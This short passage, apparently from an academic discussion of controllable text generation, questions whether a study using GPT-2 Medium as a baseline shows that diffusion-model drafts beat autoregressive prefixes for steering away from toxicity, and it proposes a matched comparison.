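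A prefix can also reveal toxicity early. Singhal and colleagues used an ordinary language model, GPT-2 Medium, only as an unsteered baseline for fluency, so their results show that drafts are good enough for steering, but not that they are better than prefixes. Testing that would require steering an ordinary language model and a diffusion model of similar fluency towards the same attribute, with the same classifier and the same total compute.
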